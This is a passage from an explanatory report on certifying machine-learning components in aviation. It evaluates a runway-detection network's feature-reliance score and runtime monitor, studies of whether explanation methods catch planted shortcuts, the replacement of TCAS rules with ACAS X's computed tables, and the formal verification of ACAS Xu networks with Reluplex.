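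W contains the head's four lists of weights, so the first factor measures how strongly the head responds to atom j. The second factor is the atom's average strength over all patches, counting zero wherever it is inactive. If the head's response to an atom is 2, and the atom is active in 5 percent of patches with an average strength of 3 in those patches, the score is 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.3. The share of reliance on content is the sum of the content atoms' scores divided by the sum of all atoms' scores.

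| | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Mean error on test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Share of reliance on content atoms | 82% | 80% |

Valentin and colleagues regard a median error of 1.9 pixels as usually acceptable, but they also write that errors above two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of meters. Half of the test images have errors larger than 1.9 pixels, so the better version is still a research model, some way from being usable as a landing aid.

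The two versions make errors of about the same size on the training images, but on the test images the version trained from scratch makes errors about two thirds larger. The measure of reliance on genuine runway features doesn't reflect this poorer generalization, though it ought to. The shares of 82 and 80 percent vary by about 5 points between training runs, so they are statistically indistinguishable, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain the gap in accuracy.

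The content label is also weaker than it sounds. Valentin and colleagues split the 512 atoms at the median and labelled the half that vary less between sources as content, so 256 would get the label even if all 512 responded only to picture style. The 82 percent therefore means that the head relies mostly on the less variable atoms, which may or may not represent the runway. To check whether they do, Valentin and colleagues looked at the most active patches for a "slightly curated" selection of four content and four style atoms. The content atoms in the selection did respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon.

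An atom can be equally common in all four sources and still represent a spurious cue, such as clear skies, the example Valentin and colleagues give. The hangar is a worse case for the method because satellite maps and a good simulator may show it in the same place. The method would then classify an atom that responds to hangars as content.

The score also does not show what would happen if a given atom were removed. The head's weights depend only on differences between patches, so an atom that was equally strong in every patch could have a high score and no effect on the estimated corners. Removing atoms one at a time and measuring how far the corners move would settle this, but Valentin and colleagues leave that test for future work.

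### A check for use in flight

EASA's guidance asks applicants to monitor a system's internal picture of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs, and Valentin and colleagues built a runtime monitor for this purpose. It combines the embeddings of an image into one summary, using the head's own weights, and finds which atoms are present in the summary. It then calculates

probability that the image is usable = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ)

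where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is present and 0 if it is absent, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. They required b to be zero or negative and every βⱼ to be zero or positive, so the monitor distrusts an image by default and each atom can only raise its confidence. A penalty on large values of βⱼ reduced most of them to zero. About 34 atoms remained, 78 percent of them content atoms.

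The monitor reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This means there is about a 96% chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen usable image higher than a randomly chosen unusable one.

Valentin and colleagues made the unusable images by cropping out all four runway corners, so the result shows that the monitor can usually detect whether the corners are in the picture. In service it would also need to handle harder cases, such as corners hidden by glare or a parallel taxiway that resembles a runway. A taxiway also has painted lines and tarmac edges, so it would probably activate many of the same atoms. Seven or eight of the 34 atoms are style atoms, so a visual quirk of one image source can raise the monitor's confidence.

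The AUROC also doesn't show how many usable images the monitor would reject. If the scores of usable and unusable images follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 that catches 98.3 percent of the unusable images (the fraction of failures that the other layers had to catch in the Xwing example) would also reject about 36 percent of the usable ones. The actual rate may be lower, but the study doesn't report it. The study also doesn't compare the monitor with simpler ones. The monitor's main appeal for an engineer is that it reports which runway features are missing, whereas most other monitors report only that an image is unusual.

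Valentin and colleagues suggest that their analysis could diagnose shortcut learning, which is a model's reliance on spurious cues. They didn't run the natural test, which would be to train a runway model on images with a planted cue and see whether the analysis exposes it. Other researchers have been running tests of this kind on other explanation methods since 2018. Their results bear on the claim that explanations help developers find faults, which Durand and colleagues conceded without argument.

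### Testing explanations on faulty models

Most of this work concerns heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two basic checks. One replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, and the other retrains the model on randomly shuffled labels. Both destroy what the model had learned, so the heat maps should change a great deal. The study also found that heat maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

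Only two of the methods passed both checks fully, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the failures. But the result depends partly on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed versions of the check described in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

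Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, then planted specific faults. They placed every bird in their training images against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting model could sort empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background, and the heat maps did highlight the background. But when the fault was wrong labels in the training data, the heat maps looked nearly the same as those from a model trained on correct labels.

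They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. With two of the three heat-map methods, the median rating was 2 out of 5 for the background-reliant model and 4 for a sound one. With the third method, it was 3 for both. Some testers recommended the faulty model even though most of them noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image. They rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

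The researchers in that study knew where to look, which a certifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the certifier's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on medical images and dog photographs with a planted cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They then tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, a measure of the model's response to a concept chosen by the user, and a list of the most influential training images. In a study with 200 participants, none of the methods helped people who had not heard about the planted cue. Among those who had, only the concept method helped, and only with cues they could see. The heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not use it.

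To establish which models relied on the tag, the researchers used a black-box test. They added the tag to images without one and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with it. They classed models as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time. Once somebody suspects a particular cue, an input-output test like this can confirm it more reliably than a heat map can. An explanation method is therefore useful mainly if it leads people to suspect a cue they hadn't thought of, which is the task where the participants did worst.

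### Newer methods, similar problems

Heat maps have not become much more trustworthy since. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. In the first set, 80 percent of the dog images and 20 percent of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of all the images had it, and in the third none did. The AUROC of the models trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs, which shows that they had used it.

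But five popular heat-map methods highlighted the watermark strongly in all the models, including those trained on images without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3 percent. The methods behaved much like an edge detector, as some had in 2018.

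This is a problem for runway detection because the white markings on dark tarmac are among the sharpest edges in the picture. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that a heat map highlighting the markings might look much the same whether the network relied on the runway or the hangar, so it may not be the strong evidence it appears to be.

Developers can also train a network to produce sensible heat maps. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted items of clothing onto photographs and planted a cue, either a colored square, a type of background or an overall tint. When they penalized networks for heat maps that highlighted anything outside the clothing, the share of importance assigned to the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the cue no longer matched the clothing rose by at most 1.6 points. Training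 the networks on extra images that showed only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. If an authority asked for sensible heat maps, an applicant could supply them without making the network much safer.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports more encouraging tests of a method that traces an error back to regions of particular training images. The method pointed to a planted patch more clearly as the patch became more common in the training data, though the researchers applied it to images in which they had placed the patch themselves. Another approach, the counterfactual explanation, uses an edited image that changes the model's answer. If removing a hangar from a picture makes the detector miss the runway, the developer knows that the detection depended on the hangar in that picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut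 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that such images are hard to make well, because the edit has to be visible to people and should ideally alter only one thing, whereas many small changes that fool a network look like noise.

A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw uninformative heat maps predicted a classifier's answers less accurately than people who saw none. A developer may not know whether an explanation is a bad one, since different methods often explain the same input differently, as *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes for models that process text.

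Interpretable models can also learn shortcuts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) deals with image classifiers that decide using concepts a person can inspect, and these still pick up cues such as snow behind wolves. But a person can see the unwanted concept in the model and delete it, much as doctors could spot and remove a misleading rule about asthma in a model of pneumonia risk.

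Explanations sometimes help developers, most reliably when the cue is visible and someone already suspects it. Durand and colleagues' concession is fair in those cases but goes too far in others.

### The argument from new conditions

The argument for using explanations as certification evidence starts from the fact that no test set covers every condition an aircraft will meet. If a network finds runways by their shape and markings, there is reason to expect it to work at a new airport, where those features will be similar, but there is no such reason if it relies on nearby buildings. Two networks with the same test score can therefore deserve different levels of confidence, and telling them apart requires knowing what each relies on.

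Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, show where this argument fits in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They list assurance about behavior in new situations among the benefits of interpretability. In their pattern, the applicant claims that a model is interpretable enough for a stated purpose and must show that the explanation method is faithful to the model, and that the right people get the explanation when and where they need it and can understand it.

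Their worked example is an eye-disease system made of two neural networks. One turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and the other turns the map into a diagnosis. Neither network is interpretable, but doctors can check the map because they would make a similar one themselves. Xwing's system has the same structure. Its network outputs the runway's four corners, which anyone can compare with the image, and the remaining steps are ordinary geometry. This makes individual outputs easy to check, but it doesn't show what the network used to find the corners.

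Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, go further and argue that certification should move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanations to structural inspection, which helps an engineer understand why a part holds, as well as know that it held in past tests. They argue that a model whose reasoning agrees with known physics is more likely to work in unseen conditions because it may have learned the real mechanism. They propose checking explanations against physical laws, watching how they change under stress tests, and treating inconsistent explanations as a sign of uncertainty. The article is an opinion piece and reports no certification trial.

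Both works also contain the main objection. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explanations can be illusory and need validation of their own. Ward and Habli cite research showing that even explanations that closely match a model's outputs can mislead, for three reasons: they may not capture causes, several quite different explanations may match equally well, and a small change in the input can change the explanation.

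### No failure rate from an explanation

A defender of the black-box approach can accept all this and still point out that a plausible explanation doesn't bound a system's failure rate. A network that relies entirely on runway markings will fail if glare hides them, and one that relies on a hangar may have an excellent record for as long as the hangar stands. After 30,000 approaches without a failure, the 3/n bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which an authority can compare with the requirement. A reliance score of 82 percent can't be converted into a failure rate.

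Suppose that a share u of approaches takes place in conditions that the tests didn't represent. If the failure rate is r in the tested conditions and s in the others,

P(fail) = (1 − u) × r + u × s

Let r be 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit for Xwing's detector, and let u be one approach in 1,000. If the network relies on a cue that is missing in the untested conditions, s may be close to 1. The total is then about 10⁻³, ten times the limit, even though the tests went well. If the network relies on the runway itself and s is only 0.01, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit.

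The measured failure rate covers only r. Critics of the black-box approach are right that s can determine whether the aircraft meets the requirement, and that what the network relies on affects s. But no current explanation method lets an authority determine whether s is 0.01 or 1. Valentin and colleagues' score couldn't even rank two networks whose test errors differed by two thirds.

Safety engineers generally treat explanations as one kind of evidence among several. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list seven families of evidence in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, including test results, formal methods, expert judgment, operating data and evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure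 safety by themselves. Combining these kinds of evidence is the hard part. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and found that researchers mostly studied explainability separately from topics such as robustness and verification.

One reasonable way to combine explanations and testing for a runway model would be to use the explanations to decide what to test. An engineer could look at the patches that activate the atoms with the highest reliance scores. If one atom responds to hangars, she could generate the same approaches with and without hangars and measure how much the failure rate changes. The authority would then judge the measured change and wouldn't have to trust the atoms.

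Durand and colleagues might call this debugging, but it would also affect the certificate, because the hangar would now belong in the operational design domain. The method would still miss any cue the engineer fails to recognize among the 512 atoms.

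## Airliner collision avoidance: written rules replaced by a computed table

Regulators have not yet approved either kind of runway model for passenger flights, but for collision avoidance they have already accepted a table of numbers that nobody can read through in place of rules that engineers could read. Collision avoidance has so few inputs that a readable model should have a good chance of matching the table.

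The readable system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). Large airliners worldwide must carry it as a last defense if air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. If a collision looks possible, it issues a traffic advisory, a prompt for the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

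Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), gives pilots similar advisories but takes them from a lookup table. The table stores the best action, or a score for each action, for every state on a grid. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners.

### How the TCAS rules work

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules. TCAS calculates the time to closest approach, or tau, by dividing the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, by their closing speed. An intruder 4 nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots has a tau of 30 seconds. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only if tau is below a threshold and the two aircraft are too close in altitude or soon will be. The time threshold is typically longer at higher altitudes.

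This calculation is misleading when the aircraft are closing slowly. An intruder 0.2 nautical miles away and closing at 10 knots has a tau of 72 seconds, which seems safe, but a slight turn could bring the two aircraft together much sooner. Engineers therefore added a modified tau that reaches zero once the intruder enters a safety buffer. They also added tests that suppress alarms about aircraft that will pass well to one side.

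TCAS then chooses between a climb and a descent. It projects the intruder's path as a straight line and calculates the separation each would give. It assumes the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It selects the direction that avoids crossing the intruder's altitude, as long as this gives enough separation, and then the mildest advisory that is sufficient. It can strengthen or reverse the advisory as the encounter develops.

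An engineer can follow each of these steps, but predicting how they will work together is much harder. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the logic, which several organizations had built up over decades, contained heuristic rules "whose justification has been lost". A recent correction to one part had caused unexpected effects in others. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

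Readable rules can also hide a dangerous fault. In 2002 an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany. An analysis by Kuchar and Drumm, cited by Kochenderfer and colleagues, found that TCAS might have averted the collision if it had properly reversed its advisory to the cargo jet.

### Computing the best action for every state

To produce the table, engineers describe collision avoidance as a Markov decision process. It has four parts:

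- The states are the situations the aircraft can be in, such as 20 seconds from closest approach with the intruder 100 feet above.
- The actions are the choices available in each state, such as "climb", "descend" or no alert.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and depend only on the present state and the action.
- The costs say how bad each outcome is.

The solution gives the action with the lowest expected total penalty in each state. Kochenderfer and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for a near collision and 0.1 for an alert. An alert is therefore worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 10 percentage points.

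Suppose that in one state the chance of a conflict is 30 percent without an alert and 1 percent with one. If the system could decide only once, the expected costs would be

no alert: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

alert: 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.11

and it should alert. But the system decides again a second later, so it can also wait. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the intruder levels off by then and the danger passes. Otherwise it keeps climbing, and an alert at that point leaves a 5 percent chance of a conflict. The later alert has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so

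wait: 0.70 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045

Waiting is the best choice, and in 70 percent of cases the pilots never receive an alert they didn't need. The general formula is

J(s) = minimum over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

where J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. Dynamic programming solves it by working backward. The costs at closest approach are known, so the computer uses them to calculate the costs one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on.

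The 2010 prototype used 21 values each for the altitude difference, the time to closest approach and each aircraft's vertical speed. Combined with the status of any earlier advisory, these values gave 2.14 million states, and a desktop computer could solve the resulting problem within seconds. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest grid points.

Engineers can check a table of millions of entries by plotting slices of it and looking for anything odd. One slice seemed to have a dangerous gap, where the table gave no alert even though the aircraft were seconds apart and at almost the same altitude. The model assumed that pilots take five seconds to respond, so an alert at that point would come too late to help and would still add a penalty of 0.1. Kochenderfer and colleagues noted that the alerts might extend into the gap if the model included some chance of an immediate response.

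They also proved that, within the model, no other logic can match the exact solution's alert rate and have fewer conflicts, so a readable set of rules could at best equal it. This strongly supports the claim that restricting a model's form can reduce its performance, but the proof holds only if the grid is fine enough and the model is correct. In one simplified test, the prototype's conflict rate never fell below 0.6 percent, while cruder methods that alerted often enough reached zero.

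### The prototype had fewer alerts but more near collisions

Kochenderfer and colleagues then compared the prototype with TCAS version 7.1 in 500,000 simulated encounters, using a traffic model built from nine months of US radar data. The intruder had no collision avoidance system. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio:

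risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it

Without a collision avoidance system, the probability of a near collision was 0.00311 per encounter. TCAS reduced it to 0.000172, and the prototype reduced it to 0.000424. Dividing these by the probability without a system gives risk ratios of 0.055 for TCAS and 0.136 for the prototype. Near collisions were about two and a half times as likely with the prototype as with TCAS, but the prototype alerted in only 13.1 percent of encounters, compared with 51.1 percent for TCAS.

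Each system prevented some near collisions that the other did not. In one encounter, both aircraft were flying level until the TCAS aircraft began to climb toward the intruder. The TCAS instruction not to climb was too weak, and a near collision followed even though the pilot obeyed. The prototype's instruction to descend came two seconds earlier and prevented the near collision. In other encounters, TCAS failed because it alerted late or because its bias against crossing the intruder's altitude led it to select the wrong direction.

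In one encounter where the prototype did worse than TCAS, the intruder was climbing at about 1,800 feet per minute, and the prototype issued an advisory to descend and pass beneath it. The intruder then leveled off, and the descent led to a near collision. TCAS also issued an advisory to descend but later strengthened it, which took the aircraft safely past. The prototype could not change an advisory after issuing it. Its model also left out horizontal motion and assumed that the sensor readings were correct. These were limits of an early design, and none came from using a table.

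Kochenderfer and colleagues recognized that certification would have to change. They wrote that the computed logic "may not be directly comprehensible by an engineer", so the safety community would need confidence that the method that generated it was sound. Simulations and flight tests would remain the core of certification. But if engineers used the computed logic only as a guide for revising the written rules, certification would change very little.

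### Tuning the costs

By 2013 the table could strengthen and reverse its advisories, and it allowed for uncertainty about the aircraft's positions and the pilot's response. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of further tuning over fifteen months. Engineers ran each new table on millions of simulated encounters and more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters from 21 busy terminal areas, listed the behavior they disliked, and changed the penalties used to compute the table.

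The first three tables alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more orders to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic the most. The engineers raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the change in vertical speed an advisory required. In the final version, climb and descend orders were 28 percent below the TCAS level. Total alerts fell by 50 percent according to the paper's detailed results, but by 59 percent according to its summary.

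| | TCAS, 2010 study | Prototype, 2010 study | TCAS, 2013 study | ACAS X, 2013 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 5.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Part from near collisions the system failed to prevent | 2.9% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Part from near collisions the system caused | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

TCAS scored differently in the two studies, so the test conditions must have differed, and only comparisons within one study are fair. In the 2013 study, there were 59 percent fewer near collisions with ACAS X than with TCAS. Engineers at the same laboratory developed the table and ran both comparisons, with funding from the FAA.

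### The European comparison

EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organization, ran its own simulations to help EASA decide whether to accept ACAS Xa. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the system with TCAS version 7.1 in encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Simulating that much flying is practical because the computer runs only the close encounters.

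ACAS Xa issued about 60 percent fewer resolution advisories. When all pilots followed their advisories, it improved safety by 16 to 24 percent, depending on whether the intruder broadcast its position. When one pilot didn't, the improvement was about 47 percent.

The second figure matters because pilots often don't respond as TCAS assumes. Kochenderfer and colleagues quote monitoring data from the Boston area in which only 13 percent of responses were as fast and strong as TCAS assumed, and 24 percent were in the wrong direction, sometimes because the pilot could already see the other aircraft. The ACAS X calculation treats the pilot's response as uncertain, which may explain why the advantage of ACAS X is largest when a pilot doesn't comply.

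TCAS still did better in some conditions:

- Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, TCAS was slightly more effective.
- TCAS issued resolution advisories in 97 percent of very close encounters, compared with 85 percent for ACAS Xa. The encounters without one involved aircraft closing very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from them.
- ACAS Xa caused more vertical deviations of over 300 feet.
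- When aircraft were climbing or descending slowly to level off 1,000 feet apart, ACAS Xa issued unwanted advisories in six encounters and TCAS in one.
- In encounters with an unequipped intruder, ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least five seconds before the resolution advisory 104 times, compared with 71 for TCAS.

EUROCONTROL recommended acceptance because the overall gain outweighed these losses. It also asked for in-service monitoring and for training material warning pilots that some very close encounters will not produce a resolution advisory.

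### How the table became a standard

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies for aviation electronics, then published specifications for ACAS Xa. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* (2019) announced a revision to fix problems that appeared in the first implementations. According to The Air Current, the FAA approved a standard for ACAS Xa equipment in 2020 and stopped taking applications for new TCAS designs in 2022. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, added ACAS X to its standards as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1.

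The standards also divide the work of certification. According to a GlobalSpec catalogue entry, a standard for the drone version, ACAS Xu, prescribes the algorithm itself, which the algorithm's developers had checked through hazard analysis, stress tests, and safety and operational validation. A manufacturer that implements a prescribed algorithm can trace its code to it under DO-178C. The manufacturer doesn't have to justify the contents of the table from scratch, because the standards bodies and authorities have already examined them.

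Europe also set criteria for a good result in advance. *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (SESAR Joint Undertaking, 2019), from the European air traffic research program, describes a list of safety and operational measures with proposed acceptance thresholds. EUROCONTROL used criteria from 2015 as its guide, so it could not simply pick the measures that favored ACAS Xa.

EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) proposed letting airlines choose between ACAS Xa, which uses an unreadable table, and TCAS version 7.1, which uses readable rules. One commenter had asked EASA to require ACAS Xa on new aircraft. EASA declined because the combined gain in safety and traffic efficiency was not proven well enough to justify a requirement, and it described the benefits as mostly operational.

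### Adoption since the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before impact. The Air Current reported that it issued no resolution advisory because the aircraft were at about 300 feet and TCAS gives none below 1,000 feet.

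ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits, so fitting it to the jet would not by itself have produced an order to climb. Equipment on the helicopter might have helped more. NTSB investigators calculated that ACAS X would have given the helicopter crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact. In simulations, a helicopter version still in development cut the risk of a near collision by more than half, according to NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

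The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and that existing ones be refitted. It also asked the FAA to study lower altitude limits. But The Air Current found in 2026 that the FAA had not certified any commercial ACAS X product. The rules require ACAS Xa only on entirely new airplane types. A manager at the manufacturer ACSS expected ACAS Xa to enter service between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress acts (AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026)).

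In April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 396 to 10 for the ALERT Act, which would direct the FAA toward new rules on ACAS Xa (AVweb, *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026). The Senate had passed a different bill, the ROTOR Act. On November 17, senators announced a compromise that would require civilian aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. The two chambers still had to settle the military provisions and pass the bill (Funk, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). Congress has therefore not yet required airlines to fit ACAS X.

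### Does the case support unreadable models?

A rule that allowed only readable logic would have excluded ACAS Xa, which did better than TCAS overall in simulation. This supports Durand and colleagues' claim that such a restriction can reduce performance, even in a system with only a few inputs. The loss in safety is less certain. The later European estimate of 16 to 24 percent is much smaller than the 59 percent from 2013, and the benefit in airline service is still a prediction because no commercial product has been certified. Fewer false alarms might increase that benefit by making pilots more willing to follow advisories. The Air Current cites FAA figures showing that pilots comply with only 65 percent of climb advisories and 70 percent of descend advisories.

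The comparisons also don't show that a computed table is better than the best readable rules. TCAS version 7.1 is an old set of rules with many patches, while ACAS X had newer probability models, better handling of sensor errors and repeated tuning. A fairer test would compare ACAS X with a short set of rules that engineers wrote after studying the computed table. Kochenderfer and colleagues mentioned a similar use of the table as a guide in 2010. If those rules kept most of the gain over TCAS, requiring readable rules would sacrifice little.

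The case is also weak support for approving neural networks. The Air Current describes the ACAS X databases as "developed with machine learning", but Kochenderfer and colleagues and Holland and colleagues describe a calculation from probabilities and penalties that people specified. Another team with the same model, penalties and grid could recompute the table and compare it entry by entry. Researchers later compressed the drone version's tables into neural networks, which raises the separate problem of whether the network matches the table, and a runway detector has no such table to be checked against.

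Authorities could also examine the assumptions behind ACAS Xa rather than treat it as a black box. An engineer who thinks the model expects pilots to react too quickly can change that assumption, recompute the table and see which advisories change. But an assumption that can be inspected may still be wrong. EUROCONTROL built its simulated encounters from radar data recorded mostly in 2015 and 2016 and did not explicitly model future traffic. That was one reason it asked for monitoring in service, which can't begin until airlines start flying with the system.

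## Drone collision avoidance: neural networks against exact tables

ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, can tell an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend. Engineers compute its tables the same way as the airliner's, but the tables for turns are much larger because they must cover the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed. The full tables take hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still takes more than 2 GB, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the practical limit for older avionics at about 120 MB. Certifying new hardware with more memory would be slow and expensive.

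The table gives the intended answer for every state on its grid, so researchers can count exactly how often a smaller replacement gets it wrong. ACAS Xu is therefore a cleaner test of whether restricting models reduces performance than the comparison between TCAS and ACAS X, two systems that differed in much more than their form.

### Replacing the table with 45 networks

A state in the horizontal table consists of seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each state, the table stores a score for each of five advisories. These are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

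Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6 percent of states, compared with 2 percent for a single neural network of 2.4 MB. This supports the first premise of Durand and colleagues, since the more readable model did worse even with 40 times the memory.

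The network learned to reproduce the table's scores, with an extra penalty for errors that could change which advisory scored best. With this penalty it reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74 percent without it. But running the network took 50 times as long as looking up the table. Julian and colleagues therefore split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time. Their paper describes networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, but the versions other researchers have analyzed have six layers of 50.

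They judged safety by simulating 10 million encounters with sensor noise.

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters in which the system reversed a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| After taking an abrupt penalty out of the training data | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| After also training with the adjustments made in flight | 1.45 | 3.1% |

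The first set of networks had 25 percent more near collisions than the table. Networks represent sudden jumps badly, and one penalty in the table created such jumps, so the developers removed it from the training data and added it back to the network's output by formula. The final set performed as well as the table. Julian and colleagues had thought that splitting the table among small networks might reduce performance, because each network learns from only part of it. In some simulated encounters, though, the network avoided a near collision that the table did not. They explain that a network's scores change smoothly between grid points, whereas the table used the nearest point.

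The final advantage, about 21 near collisions in 10 million encounters if all encounters count equally, is so small that it could easily be chance. A table that interpolated between grid points might also gain any benefit from smoothness.

### Proving statements about a network

Simulations can test millions of states, but a network also accepts every value in between. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented an alternative to reading a model or testing it. Their program of the same name tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range, without anyone needing to understand the network's weights.

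Suppose the property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input that fits the description but leads to the forbidden advisory. Showing that none exists proves the property.

The search is possible because each hidden unit does something simple. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. Once every unit is known to be "on" or "off", the whole network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

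h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

We can prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1 by showing that no counterexample exists. If only h₁ is on, y equals x, so x would have to be above 1. If only h₂ is on, y equals −x, so x would have to be below −1. If neither is on, y is 0, which doesn't exceed 1.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It starts with values that may break the on-off rule for some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after repeatedly failing to repair it. It also narrows the possible range of each value. In the small example, if x is between 0.2 and 1, then h₁ must be on and h₂ off, so neither unit needs splitting. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting about 10 percent of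 the units, the narrowed ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

They tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one:

- Two properties forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks tested.
- One limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. It held for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours in total.
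- A related property failed on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues considered this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory.
- One requires that, after a weak left turn and with a large vertical separation, the network either continues the weak left turn or advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where it did neither and disagreed with the table. The developers planned to retrain it.

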